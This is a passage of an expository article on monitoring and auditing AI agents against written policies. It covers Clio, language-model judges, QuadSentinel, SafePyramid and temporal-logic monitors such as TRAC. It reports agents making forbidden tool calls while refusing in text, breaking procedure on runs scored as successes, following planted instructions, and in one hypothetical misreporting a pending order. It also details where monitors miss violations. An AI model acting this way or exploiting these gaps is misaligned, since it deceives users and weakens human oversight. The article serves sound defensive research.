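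The harm may also happen outside the system. In another of Ojewale and colleagues' examples, an assistant drafts doctors' notes, and a hospital later notices that patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. The assistant's log contains the drafts but not the delays, so the hospital has to link the drafts to its appointment records. It also has to find out how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. Even a complete timeline wouldn't prove that the assistant caused the delays.

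### Clio and the price of privacy

The records most useful for checks are often the most intrusive. A chatbot's full log may include details of users' illnesses and debts, and a fairness check may also need data on their ethnicity. Removing these details protects users' privacy but also removes evidence that checks could use.

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use its Claude chatbot, gives up detail for privacy. It works in four stages, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes:

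1. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. The software groups similar conversations and drops groups with few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example).
3. Another model writes a summary of each remaining group.
4. A final model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

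An analyst might learn, without reading any conversations, that many people ask about disputes with landlords. Such a finding can reveal a use the company never thought to write a rule for. *Urania* (2025) reports that researchers have since applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude.

The summaries are poor evidence of compliance, though. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces one of Clio's prompts, which asks for the user's overall request in at most two sentences, without proper nouns. If a user asks an innocent question and the chatbot gives a forbidden answer, the breach may not appear in the summary. A program also couldn't use the summary to check a ban on recommending a particular investment fund, because the fund's name is missing. If 30 conversations in a million break a rule, Clio may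 drop them as too small a group or merge them into a larger, harmless one.

Clio's privacy protections are also rules of thumb without a mathematical guarantee. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of this kind for leaks, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from them. *Urania* offers an alternative based on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. In its standard form, applied to a single conversation, the guarantee is:

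probability of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy but make single breaches harder to detect. Suppose a company relies on such summaries with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and gets a false alarm 1 percent of the time when every conversation complies. If one conversation then breaks a rule, the chance of an alarm is at most 2.7 percent, because the privacy guarantee allows one conversation to raise that chance by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A better language model can't raise this limit.

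A company can avoid this by running its detailed checks on the full conversations and giving analysts only the summaries. It then has to decide how long to keep the conversations. If it deletes them and keeps only the verdicts, less data can be stolen, but nobody can measure how many breaches the check missed or rerun the check after fixing a mistake in it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company encrypts the contents of each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the other entries. To erase an entry's contents, the company has to delete the entry's key and also destroy or replace the master key for the whole batch, because it can use the master key to derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that even this would satisfy the GDPR.

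## Judging single outputs and actions against a rule

Once a trace contains the facts needed to apply a rule, a check has to turn them into a verdict. The check can be ordinary code, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language-model judge that reads the policy itself. Many systems combine these, because code can't interpret loosely worded rules and a language model may give different verdicts on the same trace.

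### One purchase order, three checks

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to order twelve armchairs from vendor 907 for EUR 5,600. The delivery address is an employee's flat, and the order includes a note: "For home offices. Manager agreed by phone." The company's rules require written approval for purchases above EUR 5,000 and forbid staff from buying things for private use.

Deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, receives the order's fields. It compares 5,600 with 5,000, looks for the ID of a written approval, finds none and returns "deny". It ignores the note. It can't apply the rule on private use unless someone defines that rule in terms of fields, for example as a list of permitted delivery addresses.

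A classifier receives the text of the order. Staff have labelled several thousand past orders as business or private, and engineers have trained the classifier to reproduce those labels. It returns a score of 0.81 for "private" for this order, and the company holds every order that scores above 0.70. The classifier gives no reason for the score. It does not receive the policy as input and has learned only from examples of how people applied it.

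A language-model judge receives the order, the note and the text of both rules. It flags the order as breaking the approval rule, because a phone call isn't written approval, and reports that the other rule doesn't settle whether home-office furniture is private. This answer is the most informative, but on another run the same judge might accept the phone call as approval.

| | Code | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
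|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Named fields | Text or fields like those in the training examples | The policy, the action and its context |
| Process | Fixed comparisons | One pass through a specialised model | A general model reads the policy and often reasons before answering |
| Output | Allow or deny | A score for each category | A verdict, usually with a reason |
| Typical time | Under a millisecond | Milliseconds | Up to several seconds |
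| Running cost | Almost nothing | Low | Highest, and it grows with the length of the policy |
| Same input twice | Same verdict | Practically the same score | Sometimes a different verdict |
| After a policy change | Edit the code and retest | Relabel examples, retrain and retest | Edit the text and retest |

If the company raises the approval limit to EUR 6,000, an engineer changes one number in the code. If it decides that home-office furniture counts as business, staff have to relabel old furniture orders and retrain the classifier, but they only have to add one sentence to the judge's instructions.

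Coded checks also make mistakes when their conditions match the rule poorly. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 coded checks for agents that use tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. Some look for a missing or empty approval ticket, and others search for suspicious words. The checks flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model behind the agent. These mistakes are at least exactly repeatable, which makes them easier to find and fix.

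### Policy-as-Prompt

A judge needs a policy to read, and many companies have never written one for a particular agent. What the agent may do is scattered across design documents. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, propose building the judge's instructions from those documents. (A 2025 paper on content moderation by Palla and colleagues uses the same name for separate work.)

A language model first reads the product requirements, technical designs and code, and picks out sentences that set limits. It sorts them into inputs the agent should accept, inputs it should reject, outputs it may give and outputs it must not give. Another model call checks each rule, and the system attaches examples from the documents. This produces a policy tree that links every rule to its source. For a human-resources assistant, "Only access resolved HR case data from the Case Portal" becomes a rule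 about acceptable inputs, so the assistant should reject a request for sales records.

The system then converts the tree into two prompts, one for judging inputs and one for judging outputs, each with rules and examples. A security engineer approves the prompts, rejects them or asks for changes. At runtime, a language model receives a prompt and one message and returns a verdict with a short reason. Ordinary code then allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert. In one of the paper's examples, the system allows an employee's request to update an address but blocks a message that contains the street address itself, because the address is unanonymised personal data.

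Kholkar and Ahuja tested both stages on two internal company applications, the human-resources assistant and a tool for a security operations centre. They compared the extracted rules with rules that security engineers had written. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, did best at extraction, finding 53 percent of the engineers' rules for the human-resources assistant and 19 percent of those for the security tool. None of the other three models found more than 18 percent for either application.

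They tested the judging stage on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, all with known answers. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Judge | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o's results good enough for a first line of defence that blocks most bad inputs. But accuracy combines missed violations with false alarms, and they don't report the two separately, so readers can't tell how many bad inputs got through. With only 100 cases, a score of 73 percent is consistent with a true accuracy of about 64 to 81 percent.

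GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models would probably judge better. The extraction results are more worrying, because no judge can enforce a rule that is missing from its prompt. The security engineers deployed both policies after minimal changes, even though the best extractor had missed four fifths of the security rules. A reviewer who reads only the draft can easily overlook missing rules.

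### QuadSentinel

Policy-as-Prompt leaves the whole verdict to a language model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, hand part of it to formal logic. Before the agents start work, a language model splits the written policy book into predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, and logical rules that combine them. The purchasing agent's approval rule might become:

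creates an order AND amount is above 5,000 AND NOT written approval exists → violation

Four components then examine every message between agents and every action:

1. The state tracker keeps a list of which predicates are true. For each new event, it selects the five predicates closest in meaning, adds any that the rules for the current tool depend on, and has a language model judge them. All other predicates keep their previous values.
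2. The threat watcher raises or lowers a risk level for each agent according to its recent behaviour.
3. The policy verifier applies the logical rules and names the predicates behind any violation.
4. The referee, another language model, decides whether to allow the event. A small model rules first, and a larger one reviews every denial.

The logic is exact, but its inputs are a model's judgements, and the referee can overrule its result. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a summary of information about dark net markets. The tracker wrongly marks the search as illegal activity, and the referee allows it because reading about a market isn't trading on it. In another, a policy forbids deleting "critical" system files, and the tracker wrongly counts a temporary log as critical. The referee allows the deletion, and a person later replaces "critical" in the policy with the names of specific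 folders. The referee can correct such mistakes, but this means a violation found by the logic doesn't guarantee a block.

Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of office tasks on websites, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. On the office tasks, QuadSentinel had an accuracy of 93.6 percent and a false positive rate of 3.4 percent, compared with 77.9 and 24.2 percent when the policy was put in the agent's own instructions. The gap was smaller on AgentHarm, where QuadSentinel caught 85.2 percent of the harmful tasks and blocked 2.3 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 82.4 and 5.2 percent for the policy in the instructions.

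That baseline isn't a language-model judge, though, because the agent polices itself and every refusal counts as a block. The closest thing to plain judging is a version of QuadSentinel with a single referee and no second opinion. The percentages fit 88 harmful and 88 harmless AgentHarm tasks, which makes the trade-off easy to see:

| Version | Harmful tasks missed | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
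| Single referee | 0 | 30 |
| Full QuadSentinel | 13 | 2 |

The second opinion removed nearly all the false alarms but let 13 harmful tasks through. A bank might prefer the single referee for large transfers and the full system for routine email. Both versions use the logic, so comparing them doesn't show how much it contributes. The study also didn't test an ordinary judge on the same policy and actions.

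The logic has a clearer benefit for auditors, because each denial comes with the predicates that caused it. A reviewer can look for the wrong predicate instead of interpreting a paragraph of reasoning. On AgentHarm, the system increased the agents' running time by 33 percent and nearly doubled the text that the models processed. When the policy changes, the team has to translate it again and check the new predicates and rules.

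### Models built to read a policy

Some developers train models specifically to judge content against whatever policy the user supplies. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company gives the model a written policy along with each text to be judged, and can change the policy without retraining the model.

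OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, when given several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b labelled 46.3 percent of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5, a much more general model. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the safeguard models are too slow and costly to run on everything. For its own products, it uses small classifiers to select what a policy-reading model should review. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of all computing power in some launches.

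*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a harder test, with policies written for 1,000 chatbot conversations at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The hardest policies have about 33 rules and use an invented vocabulary that could not have been in any model's training data. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

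| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual rules, because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong. A judge that decides each rule correctly 96 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 16 right only about 52 percent of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's scores of 54 percent on 16 rules and 35 percent on 29 rules both correspond to roughly 96 percent accuracy per rule, so longer policies alone could explain much of its drop. The fall from 38.6 to 2.0 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard is too steep for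 policy length alone to explain.

The smaller model performed acceptably when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions alongside it, but a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 separate judgements. A company that uses a small open model should probably accept the extra judgements for any policy with exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why models failed. Some models matched keywords without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes attributed to the chatbot a claim it had only quoted or denied. When a rule had an exception, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger it and overlooked context that ruled it out. Language models supplied the reference answers, and experts agreed with slightly over 90 percent of those they reviewed, so some of the apparent failures may be errors in the reference answers.

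Checking each rule separately can still be fast. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model called VFM that processes the action and its context once, then scores every rule against that stored result. On one high-end chip, VFM checked 1,000 rules against a context of about 3,000 words in 1.8 seconds, compared with an estimated 6.8 seconds for an ordinary judge of the same size.

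For each rule, VFM returns "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It returns "not applicable" both when the rule doesn't apply and when the trace doesn't contain enough information to decide. A company can ignore the first case but may need to send the second to a person.

VFM is still too inaccurate to use alone. On 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits, the version without task-specific training did no better than a program that always answers "yes". After extra training, the larger versions still approved 19 to 26 percent of the real violations, usually with high confidence. Sending only uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would therefore miss most of these errors. Although anyone can change VFM's rules in ordinary language, a new type of material may still require labelled examples and more training.

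VFM works better as a filter for a stronger judge. In a test with 543 dialogues, VFM scored an F1 of 0.885 for detecting dialogues that broke a rule, and a larger model given all the rules scored 0.922. When VFM selected the three rules most likely to be broken and the larger model judged those, the score rose to 0.946. But splitting each rule into simple yes-or-no questions lowered the larger model's own score from 0.922 to 0.807.

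### Rewording the policy and running it again

A judge's verdict should depend on what the agent did and what the policy means. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this by giving judges the same records of agents' actions with differently worded policies. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms, and some moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. The researchers also ran the original prompt several times to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording.

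| Judge | Pairs of identical runs that disagreed | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-sol in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance. All the runs used the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. Moving the exceptions affected DeepSeek-V3.2 most, changing an extra 9.1 percent of its verdicts. Irrelevant additions, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts in the four smaller judges.

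The judges that Weng and colleagues tested clearly respond to a policy's meaning. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", which is far more than any equivalent rewrite did. This seems inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in the policy. However, the policy's wording does add errors that a company wouldn't notice unless it looked for them.

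The remaining problem with GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge in the test, is that identical runs can give different verdicts. A company can reduce this by running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict, at three times the cost. The rates may be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Gemini 3 Flash returned so many malformed answers that the researchers could use only 245 of its 300 cases, so the software around a judge also needs a rule for cases where the judge returns no usable verdict.

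A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts almost never contradicted each other, but pairs of the smaller judges gave the same verdict in only 63 to 88 percent of cases. When two judges disagree about whether an action was safe, either at least one has misapplied the policy or the policy doesn't settle the question.

Vague terms account for some of this, as in He and colleagues' test of the principles behind Claude. People have the same difficulty. When Pitis and colleagues had three annotators apply criteria drawn from regulations, pairs agreed 87 to 92 percent of the time on whether a reply satisfied a criterion, but less often on whether the criterion applied. Adding the conditions that trigger each rule resolved most of the disagreements, so a team may gain more from writing those conditions into the policy than from buying a better judge.

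The same judge can also be too strict under one set of policies and too lenient under another. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.2 on two benchmarks with user-written policies, and its figures imply these error rates:

| Benchmark | Violations missed | Compliant cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSafety | 6% | 42% |
| DynaBench | 25% | 9% |

A published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform on a company's own policy. The company needs its own labelled cases, including compliant ones that look suspicious.

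### Safe text and unsafe tool calls

Many safety tests check only what a model writes, but an agent can write a refusal and still perform the forbidden action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and used coded checks to detect forbidden tool calls. They collected 17,420 runs, a third of them with extra safety instructions. In 219 of the runs with those instructions, the model refused the request in its final text after attempting a forbidden call. The scoring was strict, since in most fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden.

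Gupta and colleagues gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in ordinary chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

| Model | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 10% |

Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but not because of good judgement. It used a tool for only 11 percent of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap. Safety reminders reduced the figure for all five models, but none reached zero. These are fairly small open models, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that safe text was a poor predictor of safe tool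 calls for three of four models, while Claude usually made no call when it refused in text.

Judges trained on text have a related weakness. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several on individual tool calls. In one set of cases, users asked for harmful things. In the other, users made harmless requests, but the agent read a document or web page containing an attacker's instructions. The false positive rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall.

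| Judge | Recall, harmful requests | Recall, planted instructions | False positive rate, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (trained on text) | 85% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (trained on text) | 81% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 96% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard (trained on tool calls) | 97% | 89% | 7% |

A harmful request usually contains recognisable language, but a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment until it is compared with the user's request. GPT-4o caught every such tool call, but it also flagged most of the legitimate ones.

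Newer general models largely lack that weakness. In *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged 94 percent of tool calls correctly in the cases with planted instructions, but only 69 percent of calls that followed harmful requests, where the two text-trained judges scored 80 and 82 percent. The paper's own small model, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe actions in the same situation, scored 96 percent on the planted instructions and 74 percent on the harmful requests. When it guarded working agents on two benchmarks, successful attacks fell by 77 percent on average, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points.

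For the armchair order, the judge should therefore receive the employee's original request and the exact tool call, including the vendor, amount and delivery address. The agent might tell the employee that it is waiting for approval when it has already placed the order.

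## Checking rules about the order and timing of events

A judge that sees the exact tool call can still miss a breach, because many procedures concern the order of actions. For example, a shop may tell its agent not to ship goods until the payment service has confirmed payment. If the agent ships a lamp and records the payment afterwards, it breaks the rule, but a check that examines each action without its history passes both because each is allowed on its own.

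In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four short traces that each break a rule. In one, the agent issues a refund before checking the refund policy. In another, it makes a third transfer when the limit is two. Every call in these traces also occurs in a trace that follows the rules, so checking each call on its own can't catch any of the four breaches. A monitor that remembers earlier calls caught them all.

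Checking only the final result can also miss broken rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that had to find and cancel duplicate bookings among a customer's seven reservations. It cancelled the right two and got a perfect score from the benchmark, which compares the final database and the agent's final message with the correct ones. But four times it had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid.

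That breach is fairly harmless, but others matter more. On the same benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini acted on a telecom customer's problem before looking up the customer's data usage in 46 percent of the runs scored as successes.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a small formal language for rules about sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL rule combines statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the agent ships the order", using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Four operators refer to later steps in the trace.

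| Operator | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next x | x is true at the next step | The robot goes through the door in its next action |
| eventually x | x is true now or at some later step | The customer gets a receipt |
| always x | x is true now and at every later step | The agent stays in the kitchen |
| x until y | y is true now or later, and x is true at every step before that | The file stays locked until the identity check succeeds |

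The operators can be combined. "Whenever the robot opens a door, it must go through it in its next action" becomes:

always (opens door → next (goes through door))

The operators don't always mean the same as the English words. In English, "do not ship until payment is confirmed" covers a customer who never pays, in which case the shop never ships. LTL's "until" requires the payment to arrive at some point, so an abandoned order would break the rule. The correct formula adds that case:

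(not shipped until paid) or always (not shipped)

### Satisfied, violated or not yet settled

A monitor works on an unfinished trace, so it needs three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if no continuation could break it, violated if no continuation could satisfy it, and unsettled otherwise. The shipping rule starts out unsettled. It becomes satisfied once payment is confirmed, because the agent may then ship at any time, and violated if the agent ships before that.

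While an agent is still running, a monitor can establish that it has violated a prohibition (a safety property), but not that it has satisfied one. The reverse is true of "the customer eventually gets a receipt" (a liveness property), which the monitor can confirm once the receipt arrives. The monitor can reach neither verdict on "every invoice is eventually paid" or on the duty to answer every customer.

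One solution is to treat the end of a session as the end of the trace. When a session ends, ContrAgent, a system built by Xiao and colleagues, sends the agent a reminder of every unmet duty. It counts any duty the agent still doesn't meet as a violation.

### How TRAC rewrites a rule

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies LTL to language models with a method called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step and marks which facts are true. An ordinary program then rewrites the rule's LTL formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The rule is satisfied if the formula reduces to "true" and violated if it reduces to "false".

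The program replaces each plain fact with "true" or "false" according to its label and handles the operators as follows, where "x now" means the result of rewriting x with the current labels.

- next x becomes x
- always x becomes (x now) and (always x)
- eventually x becomes (x now) or (eventually x)
- x until y becomes (y now) or ((x now) and (x until y))

Suppose the shop's agent has two rules:

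Rule 1: (not shipped until paid) or always (not shipped)

Rule 2: always (shipped → eventually tracking number sent)

This is what happens to them over four steps:

| Step | Event | True facts | What remains of rule 1 | What remains of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer orders a lamp and writes "I've just paid" | None | Rule 1, unchanged | Rule 2, unchanged |
| 2 | The agent ships the lamp | Shipped | False (violated) | Eventually tracking number sent, and rule 2 |
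| 3 | The payment service confirms the payment | Paid | False | Eventually tracking number sent, and rule 2 |
| 4 | The agent sends the tracking number | Tracking number sent | False | Rule 2 |

At step 1, "paid" is false and "not shipped" is true. The first half of rule 1 therefore becomes "false or (true and (not shipped until paid))", which simplifies to "not shipped until paid". The second half becomes "true and always (not shipped)", so it doesn't change either.

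At step 2, "not shipped" is false. The first half of the rule becomes "false or (false and …)" and the second becomes "false and …", so the whole rule is false. The payment at step 3 can't change that. A check that only looked for a payment and a shipment somewhere in the log would miss this violation.

Under rule 2, the shipment creates a duty to send a tracking number, and step 4 removes that duty. The rule stays unsettled because the agent could still ship a replacement.

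TRAC stores each step that changed the formula, along with what remained of the formula afterwards. An auditor doesn't have to read the whole log to find out that step 2 broke rule 1.

### A guarantee that depends on the labels

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller never marks a fact wrongly or leaves out a relevant one. When TRAC then reports that a rule has been violated or satisfied, the verdict is correct and no later events could change it.

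TRAC may still reach a verdict late. If a rule mistakenly requires the agent to ship eventually and also never to ship, no trace can satisfy it, but the rewriting leaves the formula unchanged until the agent ships something. Such cases are rare in practice. The rewriting method is well understood, and Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) proved it sound in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

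The labels are the weaker part. If the labeller treats "I've just paid" as a confirmed payment, rule 1 becomes true at step 1, and TRAC permanently reports it as satisfied, even if the money never arrives.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, avoids this error by accepting approvals only from trusted code, never from a model's claim that someone has approved an action. The approval must also belong to the right case. Ferrando tested this with an agent that was allowed to send an incident report only after approval for that incident. With a separate record for each incident, the monitors blocked all six forbidden reports and allowed both legitimate ones. Without incident numbers, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. When the monitors received no data from the system that recorded approvals, they blocked both legitimate reports.

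A permanent verdict is inconvenient when labels may be wrong, so Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that restarts a rule after each verdict and can count repeated breaches. They use this version in their experiments. But restarting can cause false alarms. Suppose the payment service confirms payment at step 1, and the labeller marks "paid" as true only at that step. Rule 1 is satisfied and restarts, so a legal shipment at step 2 counts as a breach. The labeller can prevent this by marking the order as paid at every later step as well. Ferrando similarly warns that a reset can erase approvals that later decisions depend on.

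A guardrail also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. If it blocks the agent from shipping the lamp before the customer has paid, the agent has tried to break the rule, but the lamp is still in the warehouse. An auditor may want a permanent record of the attempt. But if the guardrail treats the rule as permanently violated, it will also block the shipment after the customer has paid.

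### Small labellers against large judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language-model judges on logs of agents acting in three simulated environments, with 40 runs in each. In a logistics puzzle, the agents had to deliver 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. A cooking game had four rules, including one to examine each item in the step after picking it up. A science game had five, including one to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

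The language models acting as judges received the log and the rules in English and had to find every breach. Some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some were told which facts were true at each step. TRAC received the rules as formulas and got its labels from a language model. TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and with a small labelling model it beat much larger judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling judges which facts were true didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably keeping track of the sequence rather than recognising events.

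The labellers' accuracy varied much more between environments than between models:

| Labelling model | Logistics | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Larger models did no better than small ones on the logistics puzzle. This may be because some of the puzzle's facts, such as whether a storage area in the truck is free, depend on earlier actions as well as the current one. More than a fifth of the labels were wrong, so the soundness theorem guarantees nothing on this puzzle, and the evidence for TRAC there is its measured score.

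The correct answers in this comparison came from running TRAC itself on perfect labels, which ordinary code took from the simulators. This is logically reasonable because the verdicts follow exactly from the formulas, but it favours TRAC. When a language model supplied the labels, TRAC could lose points only through wrong labels. A judge could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from its formula, or by blaming a different step for the same breach. If a formula misstated its rule, TRAC would be marked correct for applying the misstated version.

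A test with independent answers supports the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks from SOPBench, covering seven fields, including banking and healthcare. SOPBench labels each request by whether the written procedure permits it.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
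| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Language-model judge on every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. When tasks had ten or more constraints, the agent completed 6 percent of the permitted ones under the judge and 100 percent under ContrAgent.

SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form, which ContrAgent could translate much more easily than an ordinary policy document. Even so, when the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from other models, ContrAgent caught only about 75 percent. Correcting the most influential label raised that figure by just 0.3 percentage points, so almost all of the misses were due to missing rules.

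### Long gaps and many rules

To find out where judges lose track, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial traces of unrelated events, such as a red oval appearing next to a deer. The judges had to decide whether a whole trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

The simple rule required one event and then a second at any later step. The complex rule allowed 16 routes, with a choice between two events at each of four stages. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways.

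| What changed | Smaller models, simple rule | Frontier models, simple rule | Frontier models, complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Began to fail at about 10 steps and fell almost to chance | Stayed accurate | Got worse |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Got clearly worse | Held up much better | Got worse |
| More objects described at each step | Got worse | Stayed accurate | Got worse |

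More precise English didn't reliably help, and neither did adding the LTL formula. TRAC wasn't part of this test, because it makes no mistakes on these rules when the labels are correct.

The traces became longer as the gap grew, so the first experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of length. A company's logs usually have both long gaps and long traces, though. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. A current model that can write and run code might do much better by programming the check, in effect building its own version of TRAC.

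So a strong judge may be good enough for checking one rule about two events. The formal method is more useful when a company has long logs, dozens of rules, or procedures that can be completed in many permitted ways.

### Predicting a breach three steps ahead

A monitor that reacts only to an actual breach may be too late to help. If the agent has loaded a truck in the wrong order, for example, it may have no way to deliver the packages without breaking a rule. Alamdari and colleagues therefore built a version of TRAC that looks three steps ahead. At each step, a language model generates several possible continuations, and TRAC checks each one:

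estimated risk = continuations that break a rule / continuations generated

If the risk reaches a set threshold, the software intervenes. The researchers tested three interventions:

- Resampling: the model proposes five actions, and the software picks the one with the fewest predicted breaches.
- Reminding: the software adds what remains of the threatened rule, in plain English, to the agent's prompt.
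- Switching: a second copy of the model chooses the action. It knows the rules and the agent's past actions but not the task, so it has no reason to cut corners.

The tests of these interventions used simpler tasks in the same three environments, again with 40 runs each. The agents' instructions already included the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as before.

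The size of the improvement varied, so a company would have to test the interventions on its own agent before choosing one. The researchers also left out models so capable that they rarely broke the rules, which have less room to improve.

The forecasts leave out anything a customer or a tool might reply, because the simulated continuations contain no new input. They can also miss unlikely breaches. If 5 percent of continuations would break a rule, a sample of ten contains no breach about 60 percent of the time. Generating ten continuations of three steps each also requires 30 extra model outputs for every step the agent takes.

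*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from a learned model of the agent's behaviour. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that applies ordering rules while the language model is generating its action, and reports that agents followed the rules in all of its tests. According to Xiao and colleagues, this method requires control over each small piece of text the model produces, which a company that rents its model may not have.

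### Hours, rates and missing events

LTL counts steps and cannot express hours. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, points to other logics for continuous time. One of them, signal temporal logic, also measures by how much a system met or missed a limit. A simpler solution is to have ordinary code compare timestamps, as for the 72-hour reporting deadline, and supply the result as a fact. ContrAgent has a built-in fact of this kind for the time since an earlier event.

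Basic temporal logic also can't add up numbers, so it can't express a limit on a check's false positive rate over a rolling window, an example given in *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. It can't express most fairness metrics for the same reason.

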